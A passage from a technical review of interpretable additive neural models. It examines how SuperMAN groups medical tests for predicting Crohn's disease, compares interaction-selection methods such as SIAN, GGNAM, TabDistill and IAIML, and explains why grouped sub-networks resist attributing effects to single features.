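The calibration results are harder to accept. A model is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% develop the disease. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, so as a fraction it cannot exceed 1. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report 0.028 for SuperMAN, the lowest of seven models, but 2.16 for mTAND and 3.32 for a Transformer. The larger figures must be percentages. If 0.028 is a fraction, it equals 2.8%, and mTAND is better calibrated than SuperMAN. If it is also a percentage, SuperMAN's calibration is almost perfect, which would be surprising with a test set of about 1,700 people.

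### Which parts of the design matter

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested what each part of the best Crohn's disease model contributes by replacing one part at a time and retraining the model.

| Change | Loss in AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Average the tests in a group instead of using DeepSets | 19.98 ± 0.28 |
| Leave each measurement's features unprocessed | 17.70 ± 0.15 |
| Process each measurement alone, ignoring the others | 15.00 ± 2.09 |
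| Give all time gaps the same weight | 12.39 ± 1.39 |
| Replace feature groups with single-feature functions | 4.38 ± 2.85 |

The loss in the last row, which measures the value of multivariate feature groups, is the smallest and the least certain. With three runs, a mean of 4.38 and a standard deviation of 2.85 are compatible with a true loss close to zero. The row also concerns only the features within a measurement. The tests stayed in their seven groups, so it does not measure the gain from letting different tests interact. Because the altered models kept settings that suited the original, retuning might reduce any of these losses.

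The first row exaggerates the benefit of grouping tests. Averaging the tests in a group lowers AUPRC by 19.98 points to about 64, much worse than the 79.66 SuperMAN reaches when every test has its own group. A fairer estimate of what signal groups add is the difference between 79.66 and 83.93, or 4.3 points.

SuperMAN's standing against its competitors depends on those 4.3 points, since without signal groups it scores 3.7 points below GRU-D. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues illustrate its explanations with plots of single measurements of faecal calprotectin and lymphocytes, among other tests. By their own rule, a test's measurements have individual contributions only if the test is ungrouped, and in the most accurate model these two tests share a group. The plots must therefore come from a different model, and of the six arrangements, only the ungrouped one, which scores 79.66, keeps both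 tests separate.

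## How the groups are chosen

SuperMAN's best result on Crohn's disease came from one grouping of 17 medical tests. Most of the other groupings that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tried gave no benefit. Anyone building such a model has to find a good grouping among a very large number of possibilities.

### Counting the possibilities

With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, because each feature is either in a group or out of it, and the empty group does not count. Ten features have 1,023 possible groups. But a model needs a whole family of groups. If the groups are disjoint, the number of families is the number of ways to divide the features, which mathematicians call the Bell number Bₙ. To count the divisions of n + 1 features, pick one feature and decide which k of the other n stay out of its group. Those k features have B_k divisions of their own, so

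Bₙ₊₁ = C(n,0)B₀ + C(n,1)B₁ + … + C(n,n)Bₙ

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n, and B₀ is 1. Three features can be divided into groups in 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 ways, ten features in 115,975 ways, and SuperMAN's 17 tests in about 83 billion ways. If training each model took one minute, trying every division would take about 80 days for ten features and about 158,000 years for 17. Ten features can form 1,023 different non-empty groups. If groups may overlap, any selection of these is a possible family, and the number of possible families has 308 digits.

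### Grouping by domain knowledge

Subject experts can narrow the choice of groups. For example, the body absorbs vitamin B12 and folate in different parts of the gut, so the pattern of deficiencies may indicate where the gut is inflamed. This is a reason to group them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared six arrangements of the Crohn's disease tests, four of them based on medical knowledge. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

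| Arrangement | Groups | Tests that keep their own contribution | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological function | 7 | 3 | 83.93 ± 0.27 |
| Small pairs | 10 | 3 | 81.50 ± 1.3 |
| No grouping | 17 | 17 | 79.66 ± 0.96 |
| Standard diagnostic panels | 6 | 0 | 79.06 ± 3.4 |
| Data-driven | 14 | 12 | 79.04 ± 7.8 |
| Coarse merged categories | 6 | 1 | 75.21 ± 2.3 |

Only two of the five groupings scored higher than no grouping. Grouping by diagnostic panel hides the separate contribution of every test and predicts no better than no grouping. Grouping by coarse category hides 16 of the 17 contributions and scores more than four points lower. Giving up transparency therefore does not improve accuracy by itself, because the gain depends on which features share a group.

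Small changes in the grouping may matter a good deal. Like the biological groups, the diagnostic panels put the two inflammation markers together and the three liver tests together, but they split the six white-cell counts into two groups of three, join platelets to haemoglobin, and add iron to the vitamins. The panels' average is almost five points lower, though with a standard deviation of 3.4 over three runs, part of that gap could be chance.

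To form the data-driven groups, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added increasing noise to each test, recorded how the model's output shifted, and clustered the tests whose response curves seemed to complement each other. The three runs averaged 79.04 with a standard deviation of 7.8, so the best and worst runs must be at least 13 points apart, and the average is weak evidence of whether these groups are good or bad.

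Bechler-Speicher and colleagues based the biological grouping on correlations they had seen in exploratory analyses as well as on prior knowledge, and they tuned the choice of grouping like any other setting. The separate test data guard against picking a grouping that only did well by chance, but the result concerns one disease and one set of registries. A team with other data would have to repeat the search, and should include the ungrouped model in it.

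### How a more expressive model can predict worse

It may seem odd that a model able to represent more functions can predict less well. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu explain this by splitting the error into parts. Let f be the true function and g the model. If the features are independent, each function has a unique breakdown into centred terms, one for each group T, and

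average squared error = Σ (average of (f_T − g_T)²)

Leaving a term out means setting g_T to zero, which adds the average of f_T² to the model's error. Including the term instead adds the error in estimating it. A term is therefore worth including only if its estimation error is smaller than the average of f_T².

Suppose the model estimates a term by cutting each feature into ten intervals and averaging the outcomes in each cell. If the noise in each outcome has variance σ², the average of N outcomes has an error variance of σ²/N. If the true effect has size μ, this average is more accurate than an estimate of zero only when σ²/N is less than μ², so each cell needs more than σ²/μ² cases. If the noise variance is four times μ², each cell needs more than four cases, which means about 40 in total for one feature, 400 for a pair, 4,000 for a group of three and 40,000 for a group of four. A neural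 network may need fewer, but the requirement still tends to grow with each added feature.

Enouen and Liu also argue that interactions get weaker as they involve more features. For random smooth functions, they derive a formula for the combined strength of all interactions of a given order. It implies that the strength of a single interaction is multiplied by about 0.5 to 0.8 for every added feature. But the number of interactions grows, so for 30 features the combined strength is greatest at an order between 10 and 13. The formula therefore supports leaving out any particular large group, but not the idea that large groups matter little in total. That idea depends on real data having few large interactions, which is plausible but does not follow from the formula.

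In SuperMAN, merging tests can also make some functions harder to represent, because the tests in a group share one network.

### Searching a trained network for interactions

Enouen and Liu's own model, the sparse interaction additive network (SIAN), uses an unrestricted network as a guide to the groups. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the features.
2. Measure how strongly the features in each candidate group interact in that network, starting with single features and moving up to the maximum order K.
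3. Keep every group whose strength exceeds a threshold θ. A larger group becomes a candidate only if more than a set share of its subsets have passed (half, in the experiments).
4. Train an additive model with one small sub-network for each group kept. The groups may overlap.

The strength measure, Archipelago, is a version of the mixed difference. To score age and heart rate for one patient, it runs the network four times, once for each combination of the patient's values and those of a baseline case. Suppose the outputs are 1.2 with both of the patient's values, 0.5 with the patient's age only, 0.3 with the heart rate only and 0.1 with neither. The mixed difference is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. Archipelago divides this by the distances between the patient's values and the baseline values, squares the result, and averages it over two settings of the remaining features. SIAN then averages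 over all the validation cases. A group of three features requires eight network outputs per setting, and a group of five requires 32.

The heredity rule in step 3 saves most of the computation by excluding most large groups before the procedure scores them. Thirty features form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 142,506 groups of five. For predicting deaths in intensive care from 30 features, the selected model of order two has 45 shape functions out of a possible 465.

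GAMI-Net's heredity rule discards both features of an exclusive-or because it judges each feature by its own curve. SIAN's rule should keep them, because its score for a single feature measures how much the network's output changes when that feature alone changes, and in an exclusive-or every such change flips the answer. Enouen and Liu prove that for yes/no features, an idealised version of the score equals the total strength of all interactions that contain the group. Every subset of a true interaction therefore passes, and the search finds all the interactions. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the true function. In practice, the search cannot find an interaction that the network in step 1 has not learned.

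Enouen and Liu trained SIANs of four different orders on seven datasets. The first five rows of the table give mean squared error, the square of RMSE, so lower is better. The last two give AUROC.

| Dataset | Cases | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy | 19,735 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bike Sharing | 17,379 | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
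| California Housing | 20,640 | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Song year | 515,345 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Intensive-care deaths | 32,254 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson | 11,000,000 | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

On appliance energy, the model without interactions was the most accurate. On Bike Sharing, adding pairs cut the error by two thirds, but going up to order five raised it again. The unrestricted network beat every SIAN only on the two largest datasets, which fits the argument that large groups need a lot of data. Wine quality fits it less well, since it has the fewest cases and accuracy still improved slightly at order five. The unrestricted network's error of 0.374 on Bike Sharing is suspiciously high, given that XGBoost reached 0.157, so beating that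 network is a weak test.

The search also confirms that the main interaction in bike rentals is between the hour and the type of day. A heatmap of this interaction and the curve for temperature together explain 84% of the variance.

Selecting only some groups of three features seems to work better than including all of them. Kim and colleagues' HONAM, which includes every group of three, became slightly less accurate on California Housing when it went beyond pairs. When Enouen and Liu used their search to pick groups of three for NODE-GAM, the additive model built from soft decision trees, its error on the same data fell 21%, from 0.222 to 0.175. Its error on the wine data fell by about 5%. The two models also differ in other ways, so selection may not fully explain the difference in results.

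### Testing whether features can be separated

A more direct test is to forbid an interaction and see whether accuracy suffers. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Generalized Gloves of Neural Additive Models*, use this test to build the model in their title, which they abbreviate to GGNAM. They wrote with banks in mind, where a lender may have to explain each refusal and prefers the simplest model that is accurate enough. A GGNAM has three kinds of terms:

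g(E[y]) = b + Σ βᵤxᵤ + Σ fᵥ(xᵥ) + Σ f_T(x_T)

The first sum covers features with a plain linear weight, the second covers single features with a curve, and the third covers disjoint groups. To sort the features, Chen and Ye first train a linear or logistic regression and an unrestricted network, which mark the two ends of the range. They then move each feature in turn from the linear part to a network and measure the validation error. The feature that reduces the error most stays in the network, and the search continues with the remaining features until the model is within a tolerance ε of the unrestricted network.

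Chen and Ye next test for additive separation. For two nonlinear features i and j, they train the sum of two networks, one that receives every feature except i and one that receives every feature except j. Neither network can represent a term that depends on both i and j. If the sum is as accurate as a single joint network, to within ε, the two features do not interact directly.

Chen and Ye put features into the same group whenever a chain of direct interactions connects them, even if two of those features pass the test. In x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, features 1 and 2 pass because no term contains both, but each interacts with feature 3, so all three belong in one group.

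Their largest gain from an interaction was in predicting bankruptcy among 7,027 Polish companies from 34 financial ratios. Logistic regression scored an AUC of 0.677, a neural additive model 0.885 and an unrestricted network 0.908. The search found only three nonlinear features, including operating profit relative to financial expenses and operating expenses relative to total liabilities. Separating these two lowered the validation AUC from 0.913 to 0.881, whereas separating either from the third feature lowered it by at most 0.005. The resulting GGNAM has 31 linear terms, a heatmap for the pair and a curve for the third feature, and scored 0.907.

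In the heatmap, higher operating expenses relative to liabilities go with a higher risk of bankruptcy for most companies. For the tenth of companies with the highest operating profit relative to financial expenses, lower operating expenses go with a higher risk. An analyst could investigate this odd reversal, but only 271 of the companies went bankrupt, roughly 43 of them in the validation data, so both the interaction and its shape are based on few cases.

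Chen and Ye found no interactions in the other two datasets. A model with two curves and 21 linear terms scored 0.766 in predicting defaults among 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card clients, while the unrestricted network and the neural additive model both scored 0.759. A single curve was enough to predict the productivity of garment workers.

Chen and Ye retrain models because they distrust using derivatives to detect interactions. In the bankruptcy data, a score based on second derivatives missed the interaction. About three quarters of the values of the profit ratio are below 10, but the largest is over two million, so a step of the same size means very different things at different points on the scale. Archipelago also divides by distances between feature values, so SIAN may have the same problem unless the modeller rescales such features first.

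Repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. Chen and Ye put the worst case for sorting p features at p(p − 1)/2 training runs, or 561 for the bankruptcy data, though about 99 were enough there because only three features turned out to be nonlinear. When two features matter only together, moving either one into the network alone brings no improvement, so the search can end up adding features more or less at random until both are included.

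### Borrowing interactions from foundation models

SIAN's guide is a network trained on a single dataset, which may be too small for the network to learn the interactions. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, published in April, use a tabular foundation model instead. TabPFN, their main choice, learned from a huge number of artificial tables before it met any real data. Given a new table, it predicts further rows without changing its weights. It predicts well but is far too complicated to read. Their method, TabDistill, extracts only its interactions:

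1. Give the training data to TabPFN.
2. For each case, hide different subsets of the features and record how TabPFN's prediction changes.
3. Explain these changes with a short sum of terms, each belonging to one set of features. An algorithm called SPEX finds the few sets that matter without trying them all.
4. Count how often each interaction appears across the cases, and give the most frequent ones to an explainable boosting machine (EBM) as extra terms.

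The finished model makes its predictions without the foundation model, so it is an ordinary additive model. In their main tests, Jia and colleagues limited the interactions to three features.

TabDistill was compared with FAST and with RuleFit, which takes its interactions from the rules in an ensemble of trees. The comparison used 35 datasets with numerical outcomes and 44 classification datasets. With one interaction, the average ranks for absolute error were 1.82 for TabDistill, 3.56 for FAST and 6.71 for RuleFit. With eight interactions, the ranks were much closer, at 4.23 for TabDistill, 4.91 for FAST and 4.71 for RuleFit. The choice of method matters most when the model may include only a few interactions, which is also when a reader can check them all.

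TabDistill's advantage over FAST is less consistent than Jia and colleagues suggest. On AUROC, FAST ranked ahead of TabDistill with five and with six interactions. Average ranks also don't show the size of the differences. Seven of the nine ranked methods were versions of TabDistill, so FAST could drop seven places by doing only slightly worse than all of them. Full error figures are given for only one example, the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, where the average error was 536 with TabDistill's interactions and 540 with FAST's.

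All the datasets in the main comparison had fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. Nine features form only 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, so the comparison gives little evidence about problems where the number of possible groups is the main difficulty. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction often takes a lot of computation on large datasets and that any false interaction in the foundation model can carry over to the additive model.

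### Choosing under a complexity budget

A modeller can also start by deciding how many parts of the model a reader will have time to check. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, July 2026) makes this limit an explicit setting. Its model, IAIML, is a sparse logistic regression rather than a neural additive model, but its method for choosing interactions would suit either.

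IAIML divides each feature into four intervals with equal numbers of cases and scores every pair by

I(x₁, x₂; y) − I(x₁; y) − I(x₂; y)

I is mutual information, here the amount of information the features give about the outcome y. For an exclusive-or with equally common inputs, neither feature alone gives any information about y, but the two together determine it, so the score is 0.69 − 0 − 0 = 0.69. Two nearly identical features get a negative score because the information they share is subtracted twice. The score can therefore miss an interaction between two strongly overlapping features.

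IAIML-R includes the features from high-scoring pairs in a search for patterns, such as "age over 70 and heart rate over 110". IAIML-A instead gives the model the product, sum, difference and absolute difference of the two features in each pair. Under the budget K, the model keeps at most K patterns, K original features and K pair terms by default. In strict mode, it keeps at most K components altogether. An organisation could set K according to how many components its reviewers can inspect.

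Krishnamoorthy tested the models on 24 real and 16 artificial datasets. The EBM had the highest mean AUC, 0.919, and 3,273 components on average. IAIML-R scored 0.911 with 122 components, and IAIML-A 0.905 with 120. The component counts exaggerate the difference for a human reader, because each cell of an EBM's lookup tables counts as one component and a reader can take in hundreds of cells at a glance on a heatmap. Krishnamoorthy calls the count a proxy and suggests timing people as they work with the models.

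The budget seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when pairs matter but their features have no effect alone. On an artificial dataset with two such pairs among 100 features, IAIML-A scored 0.960, the EBM 0.956 and XGBoost 0.881. The EBM nearly matched IAIML-A, although Krishnamoorthy expected FAST, which the EBM uses, to have trouble with such pairs.

Predictions again got worse when patterns could combine three conditions instead of two, with mean AUC falling from 0.907 to 0.849. However, scores for pairs cannot detect interactions such as the one in an artificial dataset where the outcome depends on parity (whether an odd or even number of features are switched on) across two groups of three features. All six models in the comparison, including XGBoost, performed at about chance level on this dataset.

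### Needs, costs and blind spots

The methods differ in what they require and in what can escape them:

| Method | Groups | Needs | Main cost | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | any | experts with a reason for each group | training a model for every candidate grouping | interactions that nobody suspects |
| SIAN | overlapping | a full network that has learned the interactions | scoring candidate groups on every validation case | what the network missed, and perhaps features with extreme values |
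| GGNAM | disjoint | enough validation data to detect small losses | repeated training | interactions worth less than ε |
| TabDistill | overlapping | a foundation model suited to the data | many queries to a large model | strong interactions that affect few cases |
| IAIML | pairs | enough cases to fill a four-by-four grid | one pass through the data per pair | interactions of three or more features |

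These methods are not fully interchangeable, because a model such as SuperMAN needs disjoint groups, while SIAN and TabDistill produce overlapping ones. Merging groups that share a feature makes them disjoint, but it can undo the selection. For example, 16 pairs can link 17 tests in a chain, and merging them would put every test into a single group. Chen and Ye's rule for grouping indirectly connected features carries the same risk when a dataset has many interactions. A modeller can avoid this by keeping the overlapping groups, or by dropping the weakest links and measuring how much accuracy is lost.

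## What can no longer be read once features share a sub-network

However the modeller chooses the groups, each group's exact contribution to the score is a single number. A model with a separate term for each feature gives the reader each feature's own contribution to a prediction, a plot of its effect, and a term to correct if the effect looks wrong. Several techniques try to recover these from a trained group, but all need extra assumptions.

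### A total of zero

A group that computes exclusive-or, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both features are 1. Changing either feature alone to 0 would raise the contribution to 1, the function's highest value. But someone who saw the 0 in a list of contributions would probably conclude that neither feature affected the prediction.

Centring does not solve the problem. If the four inputs are equally common, the function averages 0.5, so the centred contribution at (1,1) is −0.5, which correctly shows that the pair lowers the score relative to the average. But a group's centred contribution can also be zero when both features affect the score. The function x₁ − x₂ averages zero over the same four inputs and equals 0 at (1,1), where changing the first feature to 0 lowers it to −1 and changing the second to 0 raises it to 1. The features do not interact in this function,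 so only the grouping hides their individual contributions of +0.5 and −0.5, which two separate curves would have shown.

A single-feature curve can also pass through zero at a patient's value, but the plot shows how much the contribution would change at other values. A heatmap does the same for a pair. A group's total contribution is misleading mainly when the reader has nothing else to look at, which is usually the case with larger groups.

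Bechler-Speicher and colleagues accept this limit in SuperMAN and assign importance to a group "as a whole, but not to its individual components". Each output of a feature group's network depends on all the features in the group, so it would be a mistake to read the separate outputs as individual contributions. If the test is alone in its signal group, only the sum of the outputs affects the prediction. For exclusive-or at (1,0), the two outputs could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 7 and −6, and the prediction would be the same.

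### From one curve to thousands of heatmaps

If each feature takes ten values, the full table for a group of k features has 10ᵏ cells. A heatmap has only two axes, so the reader must fix the other k − 2 features and view one slice at a time.

| Features in the group | Cells in the table | Heatmaps needed for one choice of axes | Possible choices of axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
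| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 6 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 15 |

In SuperMAN's most accurate model for Crohn's disease, one group contains six white-cell counts. Even the group of two inflammation markers has no heatmap, because each test's input is a history of measurements rather than a single value. If a person has five measurements of each marker, the group's contribution depends on ten values and their dates.

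A few slices may not be representative. Suppose a group of three yes/no features outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the third feature is 0, the heatmap of the first two is high at (1,0) and (0,1). If the third is 1, the heatmap is high at (0,0) and (1,1), so a reader who saw only the first slice would be wrong about every case in the second. Averaging over the third feature doesn't help, since the averaged heatmap is 0.5 everywhere.

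Some functions of many features are easy to understand. If a group containing height and weight computed a function of body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, one curve would show all of it. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* makes a similar point about nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar past cases. These had very strong interactions between features, but one can explain a prediction by showing the past cases. However, ordinary training does not steer a sub-network towards a function with such a short description, and a reader would have to find the description first.

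### Which feature owns the effect

Even a complete heatmap doesn't determine how much of a pair's contribution comes from each feature. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ appears to have an effect for each feature and an interaction. It also equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which is an interaction and a constant, with no separate effects. GAMI-Net's penalty on overlapping terms discourages shifting effects between the single-feature terms and the interaction, but does not rule it out.

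A feature's own curve can fall even where raising that feature raises the score. Zhang and colleagues give the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, where min is the smaller of the two values. Each feature's own curve falls by 0.1 per unit, but raising the smaller feature by one unit raises the score by 0.9, as long as it stays the smaller.

A statistical method called the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) removes this freedom. It splits a function into a constant, one part for each feature, one for each pair, and so on up to the whole group. Each part must average zero over each of its own features, with common combinations of values weighted more heavily than rare ones. Any effect that fewer features can express must therefore go in the part for those features. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* calls the remaining joint effect of several features a pure interaction.

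Take the function 4x₁x₂ for two yes/no features. It is 4 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If all four inputs are equally common, the overall average is 1. Cases with x₁ = 1 average 2 and cases with x₁ = 0 average 0, so the part for x₁ is +1 or −1. The part for x₂ is the same by symmetry. The joint part supplies what is missing:

| Input | Constant | Part for x₁ | Part for x₂ | Joint part | Total |
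|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |

The algorithm in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* reaches this split by moving averages out of the joint table. With a row for each value of x₁ and a column for each value of x₂, it works as follows:

1. The row for x₁ = 0 holds 0 and 0 and needs no change. The row for x₁ = 1 holds 0 and 4, which average 2. Subtract 2 from both cells and add 2 to the x₁ curve at 1. The row now holds −2 and 2.
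2. The columns now average −1 and 1. Subtract these averages and add them to the x₂ curve. The table now holds 1 and −1 in its first row and −1 and 1 in its second.
3. The x₁ curve is 0 at 0 and 2 at 1, which averages 1. Move this 1 into the constant, which leaves −1 and 1.

Each move subtracts an amount in one place and adds the same amount in another, so no prediction changes. When all combinations are equally common, one pass is enough. Otherwise, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm has to repeat. The paper proves that the amount still to be moved at least halves with each step, so ten steps leave less than a thousandth of it.

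The same method works for larger groups, starting from the top: it moves the averages from the three-feature table into the tables for pairs, then into the single-feature curves. The algorithm needs a table, and although a sub-network is a smooth function, one can get this table by evaluating it on a grid. For a group of six single-valued features, the grid has a million cells, and the result has 63 parts besides the constant. Of these, 42 involve three or more features and don't fit on one heatmap.

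### The split depends on the data

The functional ANOVA gives a unique decomposition for each data distribution, so the decomposition can change with the distribution even when the model stays the same. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the function 4x₁x₂ are independent and that each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At (1,1), the contribution of 4 splits into a constant of 4p², a part of 4p(1 − p) for each feature, and a joint part of 4(1 − p)².

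| Share of cases in which each feature is 1 | Constant | Part for x₁ | Part for x₂ | Joint part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 3.24 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 4 |

Two hospitals could use this model on identical patients and explain the high score differently. If the two conditions are rare in a hospital's population, nearly all of the score of 4 comes from their combination. If they are common, the combination accounts for almost none of it, because the average patient already scores 3.24. Both explanations are correct for their own populations, so a report that splits a score this way should name the population it used.

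The rule for splitting the network is also a choice. *The Partial Response Network* (Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2019) compares each case with the median case instead of with averages. Setting all features to their medians gives the constant. Changing one feature at a time then gives the single parts, and changing two at a time gives the pairs, after subtracting the smaller parts. Take the case (1,1). In the 10% population both medians are 0, so the constant and the single parts are 0 and the joint part is 4. In the 90% population both medians are 1, so the constant is 4 and every other part is 0, and in both populations the parts again add up exactly.

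Real models show the same dependence. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* tried three assumptions about how common each combination of feature values is: all equally common, as common as in the training data, and a mixture of the two. In additive models trained to imitate the COMPAS risk scores, the strength of the single-feature effects varied a good deal with the assumption. In a GA2M for deaths in intensive care, the age curve barely changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function involved in many interactions, could lead to different conclusions near a value of 50.

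Skipping purification is worse. In a tree-based model of California house prices, the raw heatmap of longitude and latitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, while the purified heatmap showed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

If groups are disjoint and the features can vary independently, the predictions still determine each group's total, apart from constants moved between groups. Overlapping groups lack this guarantee. If one group contains age and heart rate and another contains heart rate and blood pressure, a modeller can move any function of heart rate from the first to the second without changing the predictions, so even the group totals are a matter of convention.

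### Correcting one feature

The owner of an ordinary neural additive model can redraw one feature's curve or set it to zero without changing the others. When features share a sub-network, the owner can do this only for the whole group. In the invented intensive-care model, heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine together contributed 0.9 to a patient's total score of −0.3. If the hospital found a fault in its creatinine measurements, deleting the group's term would lower the score to −1.2 and the probability from 0.43 to 0.23, but it would also remove what the model had learned from heart rate and blood pressure.

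The hospital could instead feed the sub-network a normal creatinine value for everyone. The sub-network would then score a patient with failing kidneys as someone with the same heart rate and blood pressure but healthy kidneys, a combination that may be rare in the training data. Retraining the model without creatinine avoids this, but it can change every other term.

Purifying the group and deleting only one feature's own part can do harm. Suppose that an auditor wants to remove the influence of x₁ from the function 4x₁x₂, with all four inputs equally common. The original function gives x₁ no influence when x₂ is 0, and an influence of 4 when x₂ is 1. Deleting the part for x₁ has this effect:

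| | Original, x₁ = 0 | Original, x₁ = 1 | After deletion, x₁ = 0 | After deletion, x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The difference of 4 shrinks to 2, but a new difference of −2 appears among cases that the model used to treat alike. If x₁ were race, the edit would introduce unequal treatment where there was none. To remove x₁ completely, the auditor has to delete the joint part too, which leaves a score of 0 or 2 that depends only on x₂. This amounts to averaging the function over x₁, so the result depends on the population. If each feature were 1 in 10% of cases, the remaining score at x₂ = 1 would be 0.4 instead of 2.

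Errors in the data are also harder to find when features are grouped. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted an error in census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as careless handling of missing values might do. The model's predictions then had a spike at 38. They gave the model to eleven data scientists, six with plots from an additive model and five with SHAP plots of a tree-based model. When asked about the relationship between age and income, only four noticed the problem.

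Those plots showed age on its own axis. If age shared a sub-network with education and working hours, and those two features took ten values each, the spike could appear at all 100 of their combinations, and its height could vary between them. A reader would see it only on heatmaps with age as an axis. To repair it, someone would have to correct the function at every combination instead of smoothing one point on a curve.

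### Shapley values inside a group

A more common way to divide a group's total among its features is to compute Shapley values, which SHAP is based on. For exclusive-or at (1,1), with all inputs equally common, each feature gets a Shapley value of −¼, so both show a contribution even though the raw total is 0.

Disjoint groups make the computation much easier. If the method replaces hidden features with values from other cases, regardless of which features it has already revealed, features outside a group don't affect how that group's contribution is divided. Each group can then be calculated separately. A group of six features has 64 subsets to evaluate, compared with 131,072 for 17 features at once.

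The result is still a convention. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* proves that a feature's Shapley value is its own part of the split, plus half of every pair part that contains it, a third of every such three-feature part, and so on, but nothing about the data requires these equal shares. The values also depend on the population, because the split does. For 4x₁x₂ at (1,1), each feature gets 0.36 + 3.24/2 = 1.98 if each feature equals 1 in 10% of cases, 1.5 if each equals 1 in 50%, and 0.38 if each equals 1 in 90%.

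Splitting joint parts equally between features can also give a zero to a feature that affects the prediction. Suppose that for some patient, heart rate has a joint part of +0.6 with blood pressure and −0.6 with creatinine, and there are no other parts. Heart rate gets 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, although it is the only feature involved in both interactions. Blood pressure gets +0.3 and creatinine gets −0.3. A doctor would naturally read these numbers as two separate effects and leave heart rate out of the explanation.

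Richer explanations avoid this by listing interactions separately. An explanation of order n gives a number to every set of up to n features, and ordinary Shapley values have order one. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* proves that such explanations recover a model's own terms when their order is at least that of the model. The proof covers the way of hiding features described above, and also the alternative that respects correlations, provided the features are independent. If the order is too low, the explanation includes larger interactions in the terms for smaller sets of features.

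This result is discouraging for grouped models. A group of three features with a three-way interaction needs an explanation of order three, which has seven numbers per patient. If all six features in a larger group interact, the explanation needs 63 numbers. It then has as many parts as the purified function, so it adds precision without being any simpler to read.

Those parts are also hard to estimate. The same paper tested the estimation on checkerboard functions, which alternate between 0 and 1 like a chessboard in k dimensions and consist of a single interaction among k features. The calculation averaged over hidden features using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. With enough samples, it recovered a three-way interaction precisely. It could also reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but a precise estimate would have needed an impractical number of samples. With too few samples, it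 produced effects of smaller sets of features that did not exist in the function. An apparent effect of one white-cell count within a group of six could be such an artefact.

Lisboa and colleagues discard the large interactions. They split a trained network into parts around the median case and keep only the parts that depend on one or two features. A penalised regression selects the useful parts, and a new additive network learns and refines them. The researchers argue that interactions of many features are hard to estimate and consist largely of noise, and report that the reduced model classified about as well as the original network or better.

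Removing the parts that involve three or more features is a good test of whether a group needs to be so large. If a group of six features stays as accurate without them, the modeller should replace it with single-feature curves and two-feature heatmaps. If accuracy falls, the group was needed for those parts, and an explanation that omits them describes a different model.

### What SuperMAN's group curves show

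Bechler-Speicher and colleagues draw a curve for each group of medical tests in SuperMAN. They collect the features of all the measurements in a group and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. Then they move the inputs along that direction and record how the model's output changes. They train two models, one with each test on its own and one with the biological groups, and draw a set of curves for each.

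In the model with separate tests, faecal calprotectin, platelets and lymphocytes had the strongest effects. Higher calprotectin and platelet levels were associated with a higher risk of Crohn's disease, and higher lymphocyte levels with a lower risk. In the grouped model, the inflammation markers had the most influence, and their curve was strongly nonlinear. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues point out that both findings fit earlier medical research.

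The curves for single tests can't show how the grouped model uses each test. The grouped model, which is more accurate, puts lymphocytes in a group with five other white-cell counts and may use the lymphocyte count differently from the single-feature model. Agreement with medical knowledge makes it plausible that both models learned something real, but it can't show how the grouped model treats lymphocytes.

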